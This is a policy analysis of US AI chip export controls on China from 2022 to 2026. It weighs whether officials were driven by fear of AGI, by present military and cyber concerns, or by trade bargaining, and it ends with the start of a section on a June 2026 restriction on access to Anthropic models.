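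Interviews given years later can add what no document contains, such as who persuaded whom, but the emphasis can change with the question. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, Buchanan said the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the chip controls did not need assumptions about AGI to be smart policy. Both statements may be true, since the first is about the purpose of a wider programme and the second is about the merits of one policy. Neither establishes whether officials would have imposed the controls without expecting AGI.

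Former officials' new employers may also have an interest in how they describe past decisions. Buchanan names Tarun Chhabra among the small group who arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power mattered. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra speaks for Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls. His memory may be accurate, but a company that wants stricter controls benefits if people think the original ones were far-sighted.

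Outsiders' inferences are usually the weakest evidence of motive. Within weeks of the 2022 rule, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* presented the controls as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That was a reading of the policy's likely effect, which is weaker evidence of why it was adopted. According to Brookings, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Even if he is right, the council could have been thinking only about better weapons. If Miller relied on interviews with officials, his claim deserves about as much weight as those interviews.

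## Did the authors of the 2022 chip controls have AGI in mind?

BIS gave many reasons for restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, and AGI was not one of them. But the White House officials who pressed for the controls have since said that they expected AI to improve very quickly, which few people outside the AI laboratories expected at the time. Future AI may have been the officials' real concern, and BIS may have cited weapons because that case was easier to make. It is also possible that concern about weapons was enough to motivate the controls.

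### What the 2022 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The bureau scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The rate of data exchange matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, which have to keep sharing their results.

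The scoring suggests that BIS was aiming at AI. At the 64-bit precision that weapons simulations usually need, the A100 would have scored only 19.5 × 64 = 1,248, about a quarter of the limit. BIS dealt with simulations mainly through a separate control on items for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as machines able to perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or twice as many at 32 bits, within a limited space. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit figure. Officials who cared only about weapons simulations could have relied on that control alone, although it is easier to stop a chip at the border than to find out what a buyer does with it. The threshold doesn't show what officials feared China would use AI for.

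BIS said it would normally refuse licences, but would consider applications case by case for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

Since advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American technology, Washington also claimed control over chips that foreign companies made abroad. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the White House, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the first Trump administration had used this method in 2020 to cut Huawei off from the chipmaker TSMC. The Biden team extended it to China as a whole.

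### From China to most of the world

Nvidia responded by slowing the A100's data links to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the slower chip in China as the A800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about data links. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density (score per square millimetre) of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could have matched one large chip by combining several small ones.

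BIS also created a lower tier of chips, which exporters could send to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. That tier started at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20, which the US government blocked and then released in 2025, scores 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9, so it falls just below the tier.

BIS expected to approve most sales to the countries it added in 2023, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It treated most of these countries as possible routes to China rather than as dangers in themselves.

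The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 went much further. Exporters would need a licence to send the most powerful chips to any buyer in any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* reports that the rule exempted 18 allies, capped imports by about 120 countries, and shut out adversaries such as China and Russia. The cap for most countries was 790 million points through 2027, on the same scale that BIS used for single chips. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,832, so a country could import about 50,000 of them.

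The framework also restricted the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of a model's abilities. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit, so the control was aimed at the next generation of models. An American cloud company that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad would have to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies.

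BIS dropped enforcement of the AI diffusion rule two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### The reasons BIS published

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly described things it said China was already doing. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. BIS cited a 2021 intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It also tightened the limits on 28 Chinese organisations already on its export blacklist. Four had been there since 2015 because officials believed their supercomputers were supporting work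 on nuclear weapons.

All these reasons would hold even if AI stopped improving. Only a small part of the text concerns future developments. BIS noted that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop" AI for harmful uses.

BIS called its concerns "immediate" and put the rule into force without asking for public comments first. A sudden danger doesn't explain this haste well, because officials had been working on the controls since 2021 and Biden had reportedly approved them by early 2022. BIS gave a better explanation in 2023, when companies complained. With six months' warning, it said, Chinese buyers could have stockpiled equipment. A government would want to prevent that whatever it feared, so the haste is poor evidence of motive.

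By 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was writing about models as well as computers. It named frontier models as a danger because they could help China with uncrewed combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks. It had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train models almost as well as those above them. It also asked the public how to exempt chips that would raise no concern about training large AI systems. The ability to train a large model had become central to deciding which chips to restrict, but BIS still worried about the models because of their military uses. Some of that worry would have remained even if AI progress had stopped in October 2023, since armed forces already used software to recognise targets. But BIS also wrote of the "potential" of frontier models, and much of that potential depended on the models improving.

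The justification for the January 2025 rule explicitly depends on further AI progress. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that as models "continue to improve" they would help hostile users carry out cyberattacks, gain military and intelligence capabilities, and build weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on chemical or biological data might guide an amateur through designing and producing a weapon. Although that danger lies in the near future, it counts as a present security concern because it involves a specific kind of attack.

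None of these passages mentions a rival gaining lasting dominance. The 2023 and 2025 rules do quote a 2018 law, which states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. Congress passed that law two years before the publication of the scaling laws that later impressed the White House, so quoting it is little evidence that BIS feared AGI.

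### "As large of a lead as possible"

In a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, Sullivan went further than BIS did. He said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips.

A government that only wanted to keep chips out of nuclear laboratories would not need the largest possible lead. The speech also helps explain why BIS set a fixed limit in 2022, whereas earlier administrations had repeatedly raised the limits on supercomputers.

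But a large lead is useful for many purposes, and Sullivan did not single out AGI. He grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum computing, and said that this family of technologies, biotechnology and clean energy would matter most in the coming decade. He also argued that the export controls imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had shown that such measures could wear down an enemy's forces. An official who expected a long military and industrial rivalry with China could have given the same speech without considering AGI.

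The controls also fell short of the speech. Ben Buchanan, then a White House adviser, told ChinaTalk that Washington could have tried to keep nearly all chipmaking equipment, including foreign equipment, out of China. It negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan instead. It also took about two more years to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. If officials had believed that losing the race meant permanent domination, a quarrel with two allies would have mattered little by comparison. The compromise is better evidence about the government as a whole than about Buchanan, who wanted stricter controls from the beginning.

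### What the officials expected

Buchanan traces his own conviction to two events in 2020. First, Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a paper on scaling laws that, in Buchanan's words, "put real math behind the intuition" that computing power mattered. Then OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much larger and more capable than its predecessor. Buchanan says these events convinced him and others who were about to join the Biden administration. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should shift its attention from data to computing power. Because he wrote the article at the time, it supports his later account better than another interview would.

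McGuire remembers the same expectation. His team thought scaling would hold, so a model that seemed only adequate in 2021 could soon become extremely good.

We can therefore be fairly confident that the people who proposed the controls expected rapid progress in AI, but this does not mean they feared AGI-enabled dominance. An air force planner in 1935 might have expected aircraft to improve quickly, and wanted his country to have the best ones, without believing that whoever built the first jet would rule the world.

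McGuire says the team worried about AI that could run an army's logistics, make better decisions than commanders, fly autonomous weapons and give its owner an advantage in cyber operations. He also cites the economic benefits of being ahead. He thought a model that could think as well as humans would be extraordinarily valuable "even at niche tasks, let alone at every task". His argument therefore works with AI well short of AGI, but it still depends on progress, because no model of 2022 could do most of these things reliably.

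Sullivan describes the purpose similarly. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that the "original impetus" was to deny a competitor a national security advantage. That advantage might be a particular weapon or a very powerful general AI that improved all of a country's military and intelligence work. The second comes close to AGI, but Sullivan treats it as an especially valuable military technology, much as he treats jet engines, where a country can fall behind and catch up later.

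He does describe something like a decisive strategic advantage in one remark, where he says he wants to ensure that no other country gets so far ahead that it can "just put us at risk and there's nothing we can do about it". But he was talking about what Washington should do next, not about 2022. In the same interview he said the United States and China should assume that neither will simply win, and that it was too soon to take a position on strategic dominance.

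### Whether they would have acted anyway

Buchanan says the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies." In support, he recalls that officials justified them by talking about nuclear weapons and codebreaking before even considering very powerful AI, and he says everything in that justification was true. It could still have left out part of the officials' motive.

Buchanan's choice of words suggests that AGI played some part in his group's thinking about the export controls. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* links the October 2022 rule to the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidised American chip factories, but Buchanan treats them separately. He says the CHIPS Act was not an AGI-focused policy at all, whereas he says only that the export controls would have been sensible without any assumptions about AGI. If his group had not considered AGI, he could have made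 the stronger claim about both.

In his March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, Buchanan said that chip controls were unusual because officials could adopt them early to gain time, without a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. This is strong evidence that he valued the controls partly for their effect on future AI, but weaker evidence about the 2022 decision, since he was also describing later work such as the AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up in 2023.

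McGuire says that everyone on the team expected a very positive return from the controls "no matter what", which means even if scaling failed. This is a stronger claim than saying the controls were a good bet. Suppose they cost $10 billion, and bring benefits of $100 billion if scaling holds but only $4 billion if it fails. At even odds the expected benefit is $52 billion, so the controls are a good bet, but they lose money if scaling fails. If McGuire is right, the team had enough reason to act without any theory about AGI.

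That claim fits less well with another of McGuire's remarks, that the controls were always supposed to become more punishing as frontier models needed more chips. This would happen only if developers kept gaining from extra computing power. If scaling had failed in 2023, the controls would still have hampered Chinese supercomputers, but they would have lost much of the effect on AI that McGuire describes. The team may have thought the policy worthwhile either way but cared mainly about the case in which scaling held.

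### How language models changed the policy

Under Sullivan's policy of a "small yard, high fence", Washington would strictly control a few technologies with military uses and leave most trade alone. Sullivan says generative AI and large language models made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". His account matches the published rules, whose focus moved from weapons laboratories in 2022 to frontier models in 2023 and model weights in 2025.

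The host, Nathan Labenz, suggested to Sullivan that the scope of the controls had grown. Labenz said that supporters first wanted to deny China particular military applications, then frontier models, and that by 2025 some hoped only that America could run ten times as many AI workers as China. Sullivan replied that the aim was still a national security advantage. This may be true, but an aim that broad can justify restricting almost any useful technology.

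Sullivan also said that powerful, transformative AI within the next couple of years was a "distinct possibility", and that he had taken it very seriously as national security adviser, but he did not say when he began to do so. According to Labenz, AI was a relatively small part of his work for most of his four years in the post. He had also read and widely shared *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon begins to improve itself, but it came out in April 2025, after he had left office. His views in 2025 are weak evidence of what he thought in early 2022.

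### The rest of the government

Buchanan names only five people in his group: himself, McGuire, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. This supports Triolo's claim that a few advisers drove the controls. Triolo also claims that a belief in decisive strategic advantage guided officials, but neither Buchanan nor McGuire gives that as the reason.

The five could not impose the controls alone. Other agencies had to agree, and Buchanan describes the process as a slog. At one meeting somebody told him that he had worked out the theory but the others were dealing with practice. He thinks it was right to make his group argue its case, because the controls would hurt a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and cut a huge country off from an important technology.

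Pentagon officials could have supported the rule because of missiles, and State Department officials because of surveillance, without believing in scaling laws. They may also have believed in scaling laws and not said so in public. We would need to see the agencies' records to know. The testimony we have comes from people who won the argument, including Buchanan, who discloses that he now advises Anthropic.

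### Which explanation fits each rule

Present security concerns are probably enough to explain the October 2022 controls, as long as they include military uses of AI that officials expected within a few years. This is close to certain for the supercomputer control and the limits on the 28 organisations, because both continued a policy dating from 2015. It is less certain for the countrywide limit on AI chips.

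A good argument against this conclusion is that Washington had worried about Chinese supercomputers and missiles for years, but had responded by blacklisting particular organisations. It restricted AI chips for all of China only after people who believed in scaling had joined the White House. The older concerns were evidently not enough by themselves to produce such a broad limit.

Officials had also come to believe that military-civil fusion made it pointless to blacklist one buyer at a time, and the Huawei case had given them a way to control chips made abroad. The group's belief in scaling probably still made a difference. Without it, BIS might have stopped at supercomputers, or chosen a threshold that had less to do with AI. But on McGuire's and Sullivan's accounts, faster progress mattered because it would make China's armed forces and spies more capable. They could have held that view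 without expecting anyone to gain lasting dominance.

Fear of AGI alone might also have been enough for one or two members of the group. But to conclude that either motive would have been enough for the government, we would need evidence that the other agencies would have accepted a rule based on AGI alone. Buchanan's account of the meetings suggests that they would not have.

The January 2025 rule is harder to explain by present security concerns. McGuire describes it as a way to make sure that data centres around the world were trustworthy and not fronts for Chinese companies. That would explain requiring licences and inspections in countries where smugglers operate, but not capping the number of chips that Portugal or Switzerland could buy, or telling American cloud companies to keep half of their computing power at home. Those provisions make more sense if officials also cared about where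 developers would train the most powerful future models. The limit on model weights also suggests a concern with future models, since it was set well above GPT-4.

Sullivan's comments on the Gulf states support this reading. He said he would sell them chips, but only up to a limit, because he did not want leading frontier models trained there. He was responding to Labenz's worry that an AI in Saudi Arabia might start improving itself beyond American control, and he agreed very strongly that such training should stay in the United States. But his reasons were also economic, since he did not want America to depend on the Middle East for computing power as it once had for oil.

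Officials most plausibly needed both motives to issue the January 2025 rule. It sacrificed far more sales and goodwill than its predecessors, the goodwill being that of the countries it capped, and Washington could have fought smuggling with a less damaging measure. Fear of a rival's AGI probably would not have been enough on its own either. Sullivan regarded near-term transformative AI as possible but not certain, and Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule as the product of a broad process among agencies, many of which had more immediate worries.

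This answer is much less certain than the one for 2022. The three officials say little about how the government chose the caps, and some of what looks like fear of AGI could be a desire to keep a valuable industry at home.

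## If Washington feared Chinese AGI, why did it sell China chips?

The second Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again three months later, and then approved the H200, which is almost seven times as powerful. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The same administration made all these decisions, so a change of president can't explain why they differ. It is hard to see why officials would sell China the hardware to build AGI if they believed a Chinese AGI would bring lasting domination.

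### The H20, blocked and released

The Trump administration began by tightening export controls on chips. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of new rules that started in Biden's last weeks and continued under Trump. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The chip's processing power was just below Biden's limits, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

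In May BIS stopped enforcing Biden's worldwide licensing system, but the same week it warned chip suppliers about data centres that train models for Chinese companies, Mondaq reports. BIS said such work, wherever it took place, was a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The administration reversed the H20 decision in July, and two cabinet members linked the reversal to trade. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Reuters the administration had put the chip into its trade deal with China along with rare-earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip". These statements are good evidence of a bargaining motive, though officials who have made a concession have a reason to claim they got something for it. Lutnick also gave a commercial reason. He said China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best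 chip, and that he wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology.

Phenomenal World quotes a letter in which security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the sales a "strategic misstep" that endangered America's military and economic lead in AI. When the administration asked for ideas on AI policy in March, no major technology company suggested selling China leading American hardware. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales, but this does not make the chips less useful to an army or an AI laboratory.

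### The H200 and its conditions

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, and said he had told Xi Jinping. The US government would take a 25% cut of the sales, according to JD Supra. BIS put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the new limit just below 21,000 on the scale it uses for chips, with a separate limit on memory speed. The H200 scores 15,832. China still could not buy Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000. An exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order, and that China would receive no more than half as many units of the chip as American customers had. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

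Sales to China could be large even if limited to half of the American total. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to sell 500,000 to China. Those chips would have provided ten times as much computing power as Biden's January 2025 rule would have allowed most countries to import through 2027.

Each shipment also had to pass tests at an independent laboratory in the United States. The tests let officials check that the chips were what the exporter claimed, and they also brought chips made in Taiwan into the country on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington raised tariffs on chips of the same performance alongside the rule. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff on arrival was a convenient way for the government to collect its share.

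Officials gave several reasons for the sales. Trump mentioned jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The rule cites the need to maintain America's "technological superiority", and BIS said the conditions on sales were meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

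The cap fits that last reason. BIS set China's allowance relative to American purchases, whereas a government worried about a particular weapon would base the cap on how many chips the weapon needs. A relative cap makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead in AI, for whatever purpose, but equally if it is to keep American buyers from running short.

One part of the rule is hard to reconcile with any security motive. BIS would review a Chinese company's request to import H200s into Shanghai case by case, but would normally refuse if the company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, where American officials can carry out inspections far more easily. Officials may have wanted to keep all the sales within a single system of tests and fees, or to avoid reopening a route that smugglers had used.

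The sales turned out to be small. Testimony in July 2026 described H200 exports as "minimal", and Beijing had been discouraging Chinese firms from buying the chip. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites a headline in which David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, says that China is "rejecting" the H200. The low sales are weak evidence of Washington's motive, because the officials who approved them in December had to assume that China might buy as many chips as the rule allowed.

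### Renting American chips abroad

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in those four countries could apparently rent computing power to Chinese firms legally.

BIS now says this was never legal. The 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS reads that to include chips in another country that serve a Chinese customer. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this reading contradicts BIS's earlier advice to companies, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. If the practice was illegal, Washington tolerated it for three years.

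The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended that tolerance for large customers. It requires a licence for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of computing power, which equals about 750 H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. A Chinese company also can't hire a foreign firm to train the model for it, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient is American-owned.

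By a rough calculation, 750 H200s would take more than two years to perform the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. This assumes that each chip runs at about 40% of its peak speed of roughly 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is typical when training a large model. Under the limit, a Chinese firm can therefore rent enough computing power to run a business or train a modest model, but not to train a new frontier model in a useful time.

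The exemptions have a similar focus. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies, unless those systems incorporate generative models. Officials were evidently worried about the training and use of large generative models, but the exemptions don't show whether they feared AGI. The same models also help hackers, and the rule's stated purpose, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

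BIS guidance issued on 1 December gives some data centres that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. BIS will consider their requests case by case, which is milder than a presumption of denial and leaves Washington free to approve some of the business if relations improve.

### The expected delays, and the action against distillation

The rule may soon slow releases from two Chinese developers. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the model was behind schedule and that one source thought the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas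 computing power.

These predictions come from anonymous sources. Some of Zhipu's delay must have other causes, because the model was already late when the rule was a week old and existing data centres still had almost three months to comply. Paul Triolo expects the effects to differ between developers. He told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

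American developers are meanwhile trying to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement, which it attributes to a new architecture.

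Distillation and rented chips help developers at different stages of building a model. Developers first give a model its basic abilities in a huge training run, called pretraining, and then refine how it handles particular tasks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner than limits on computing power, by slowing the refinements that developers release between major models. The limits on computing power would mainly affect pretraining, and so the next flagship models.

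Anthropic and OpenAI's campaign against distillation is weak evidence of what the government fears. The companies lose customers when a competitor copies their models cheaply, so they would fight distillation even if no official worried about AGI.

### What officials said about AGI

In August 2025 Sacks wrote that the predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He argued that no model was improving itself and leaving the others behind, and that the leading models were at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that month that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction. If they were right, denying China chips for a few years would gain little, and Washington might do better to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

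The dates only partly support the view that these doubts caused the sales. Both men posted after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many observers, several weeks after the administration allowed H20 sales. They may have held this opinion earlier, but they could also have been defending a decision already made. Doubts about AGI are a more plausible motive for the H200 sales, which Trump announced four months after the posts.

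Official language had changed by September 2026. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Seven weeks later, BIS used the new term when it announced the rule on remote access. The change in vocabulary is not enough to show that officials had stopped doubting AGI, begun to fear superintelligence, and tightened the controls as a result.

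The order does not support that conclusion. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of "super intelligence", which is whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Federal law applies that term to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that recommends shoes therefore counts as "super intelligence" under the order, yet the November rule exempts such programs.

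Trump's stated reasons for the new term were about promotion, not danger. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump refers in the order to AI's "limitless opportunities" and tells agencies not to acknowledge the old name. BIS therefore had to write "super intelligence" in its November announcement regardless of its views on the future of AI. The phrase would have been much better evidence of those views if officials had used it in a private memo before the order.

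### Trade talks or AI progress?

The controls should have changed with AI progress if officials were acting on fear of a rival's AGI, or with relations with Beijing if they were bargaining.

| Decision | Relations with Beijing | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: Washington blocks the H20 | Both countries are raising tariffs, and China restricts rare earths | DeepSeek's R1 has come close to the best American models in January |
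| July 2025: Washington releases the H20 | The two countries have made a trade deal in June | No clear slowdown; doubts spread after GPT-5 in August |
| November 2025: Washington suspends its expanded blacklist | Trump and Xi have agreed a truce | Models continue to improve |
| December 2025: Trump approves H200 sales | The truce holds | Anthropic has just disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude |
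| November 2026: Washington restricts overseas data centres | China has proposed its own export controls in October | Frontier models can complete simulated attacks on whole networks |

Trade explains the decisions of 2025 better than fear of Chinese AGI does. Either could explain the April restriction on the H20, since R1 had alarmed Washington and the tariff war was at its height. But no development in AI between April and July made the chip safe to sell to China, whereas Lutnick and Bessent both said it was part of the trade deal.

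The expanded blacklist is an even clearer case. When BIS issued that rule in September 2025, Kessler said that loopholes had undermined national security for too long and that BIS was closing them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025). Six weeks later the government suspended the rule under its deal with China, although the loophole was as dangerous as before. In January, Kessler defended the H200 sales by saying that export controls should evolve with technology. His statements fit whatever policy the government had just adopted, so they are weak evidence of why the policy changed.

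The H200 decision also counts against the present-security explanation. If Washington had mainly feared Chinese hackers, it should have tightened controls after Anthropic's report, but Trump approved sales of a far better chip within a month. A chip ban would not have stopped those hackers, but that does not explain why officials came to consider the H200 less useful to China's army.

The November 2026 rule is harder to classify. AI had improved enormously, and Chinese firms were training strong models on rented American chips, so both security explanations predict tighter controls. But other events could also explain the timing. Congress was preparing stricter laws, Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal, and China had published its own draft controls a month earlier. Morrison Foerster also describes worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense congressional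 oversight as background to the rule.

Bargaining explains which second-rate chips China could buy and when, but not why the best ones were never for sale. The reason could be AGI, military power or commercial advantage.

### Whether a seller can still fear AGI

Officials can answer that they sold only older chips, but on BIS's scale a Chinese laboratory could match one B200 with a little over two H200s, though it would need more electricity and space. Suppose American customers bought a million H200s and three million B200s, and China bought the 500,000 H200s it would then be allowed. China's purchases would equal about 6% of American computing power from these chips. That would hardly threaten the American lead, but it might roughly double China's supply, because Huawei's output is so small. An official who cared only about staying ahead might accept that doubling, but it should concern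 anyone who feared that China might reach AGI at all.

A better answer is that sales could weaken China in the long run. If Chinese developers buy from Nvidia, Huawei earns less and has less to spend on developing its own chips. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Chinese factories can make the equivalent of 200,000 H200s this year and that Nvidia could sell China 500,000 a year. Chinese output doubles each year under a ban but grows by only 50% if Nvidia competes. China gets fewer chips under the ban in each of the first three years, but in the fourth it gets the equivalent of 1.6 million, compared with about 1.2 million if sales are allowed.

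Under these assumptions, someone who expects the decisive period within three years should ban the chips, while someone who expects it later has a reason to sell them. Both may be equally afraid of a Chinese AGI. Sacks's doubts about a rapid take-off are consistent with the second position, but equally consistent with having no fear of a Chinese AGI. The argument also depends on China buying enough chips to hurt Huawei, which it did not, and on Huawei growing much faster under a ban, which Anthropic disputes.

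Officials may also have disagreed. Phenomenal World describes a White House divided between national security specialists and a technology camp led by Sacks. If so, the sales show that the technology camp won in 2025, and the security specialists may have feared AGI all along. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes that unusual wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it. The security specialists may therefore have prevailed that time. But the camps don't divide neatly by department, since Bessent's Treasury had used the H20 in bargaining the year before.

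The sales are still good evidence of what the people who approved them believed. An official who thought China was likely to build AGI within two or three years, and that this would let it dominate the United States permanently, would not allow H20 sales in exchange for magnets or H200 sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. They probably did not believe both things. They may have thought AGI was distant, or expected it soon without thinking it would let one country dominate the others.

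The sales are also relevant to whether the two countries are in a race at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), written in October, argues that this is far from clear. Rendall and his colleagues see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no obvious Chinese attempt to reach superintelligence first. They think the repeated loosening of chip controls, including the H200 decision, suggests that the United States has "not consistently adopted a racing posture" either.

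This claim about what Washington does is easier to defend than one about what officials fear. A government can be afraid and still act inconsistently because of lobbying, a trade deal or a divided cabinet. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their argument is weaker if racing means building AI as fast as possible, since an administration can sell older chips to a rival while removing every obstacle for its own developers. The November rule, issued a month later, does not refute them, because one restriction after eighteen months of concessions is still inconsistent. But they also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes America is racing, and a rule that could delay China's next flagship models gives it more reason to believe that.

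## Was the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models about hacking or about keeping a lead?

Chip controls limit what other countries can build, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two finished models. It barred all foreigners from using them, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Concern about hackers alone doesn't easily explain such a broad ban, and officials trying to preserve an American lead would probably not have dropped it after 18 days.

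### From April to the release of Fable 5

In April, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, mainly security vendors and large technology companies. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story that relies largely on two unnamed White House officials, describes a list of 111 recipients that Anthropic submitted some weeks before the June order and that officials approved. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more organisations already had access. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

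Anthropic cut the company off, but one official said that the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were already pushing for export controls. Others in the administration urged caution. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name and said that nobody had threatened export controls before 12 June.

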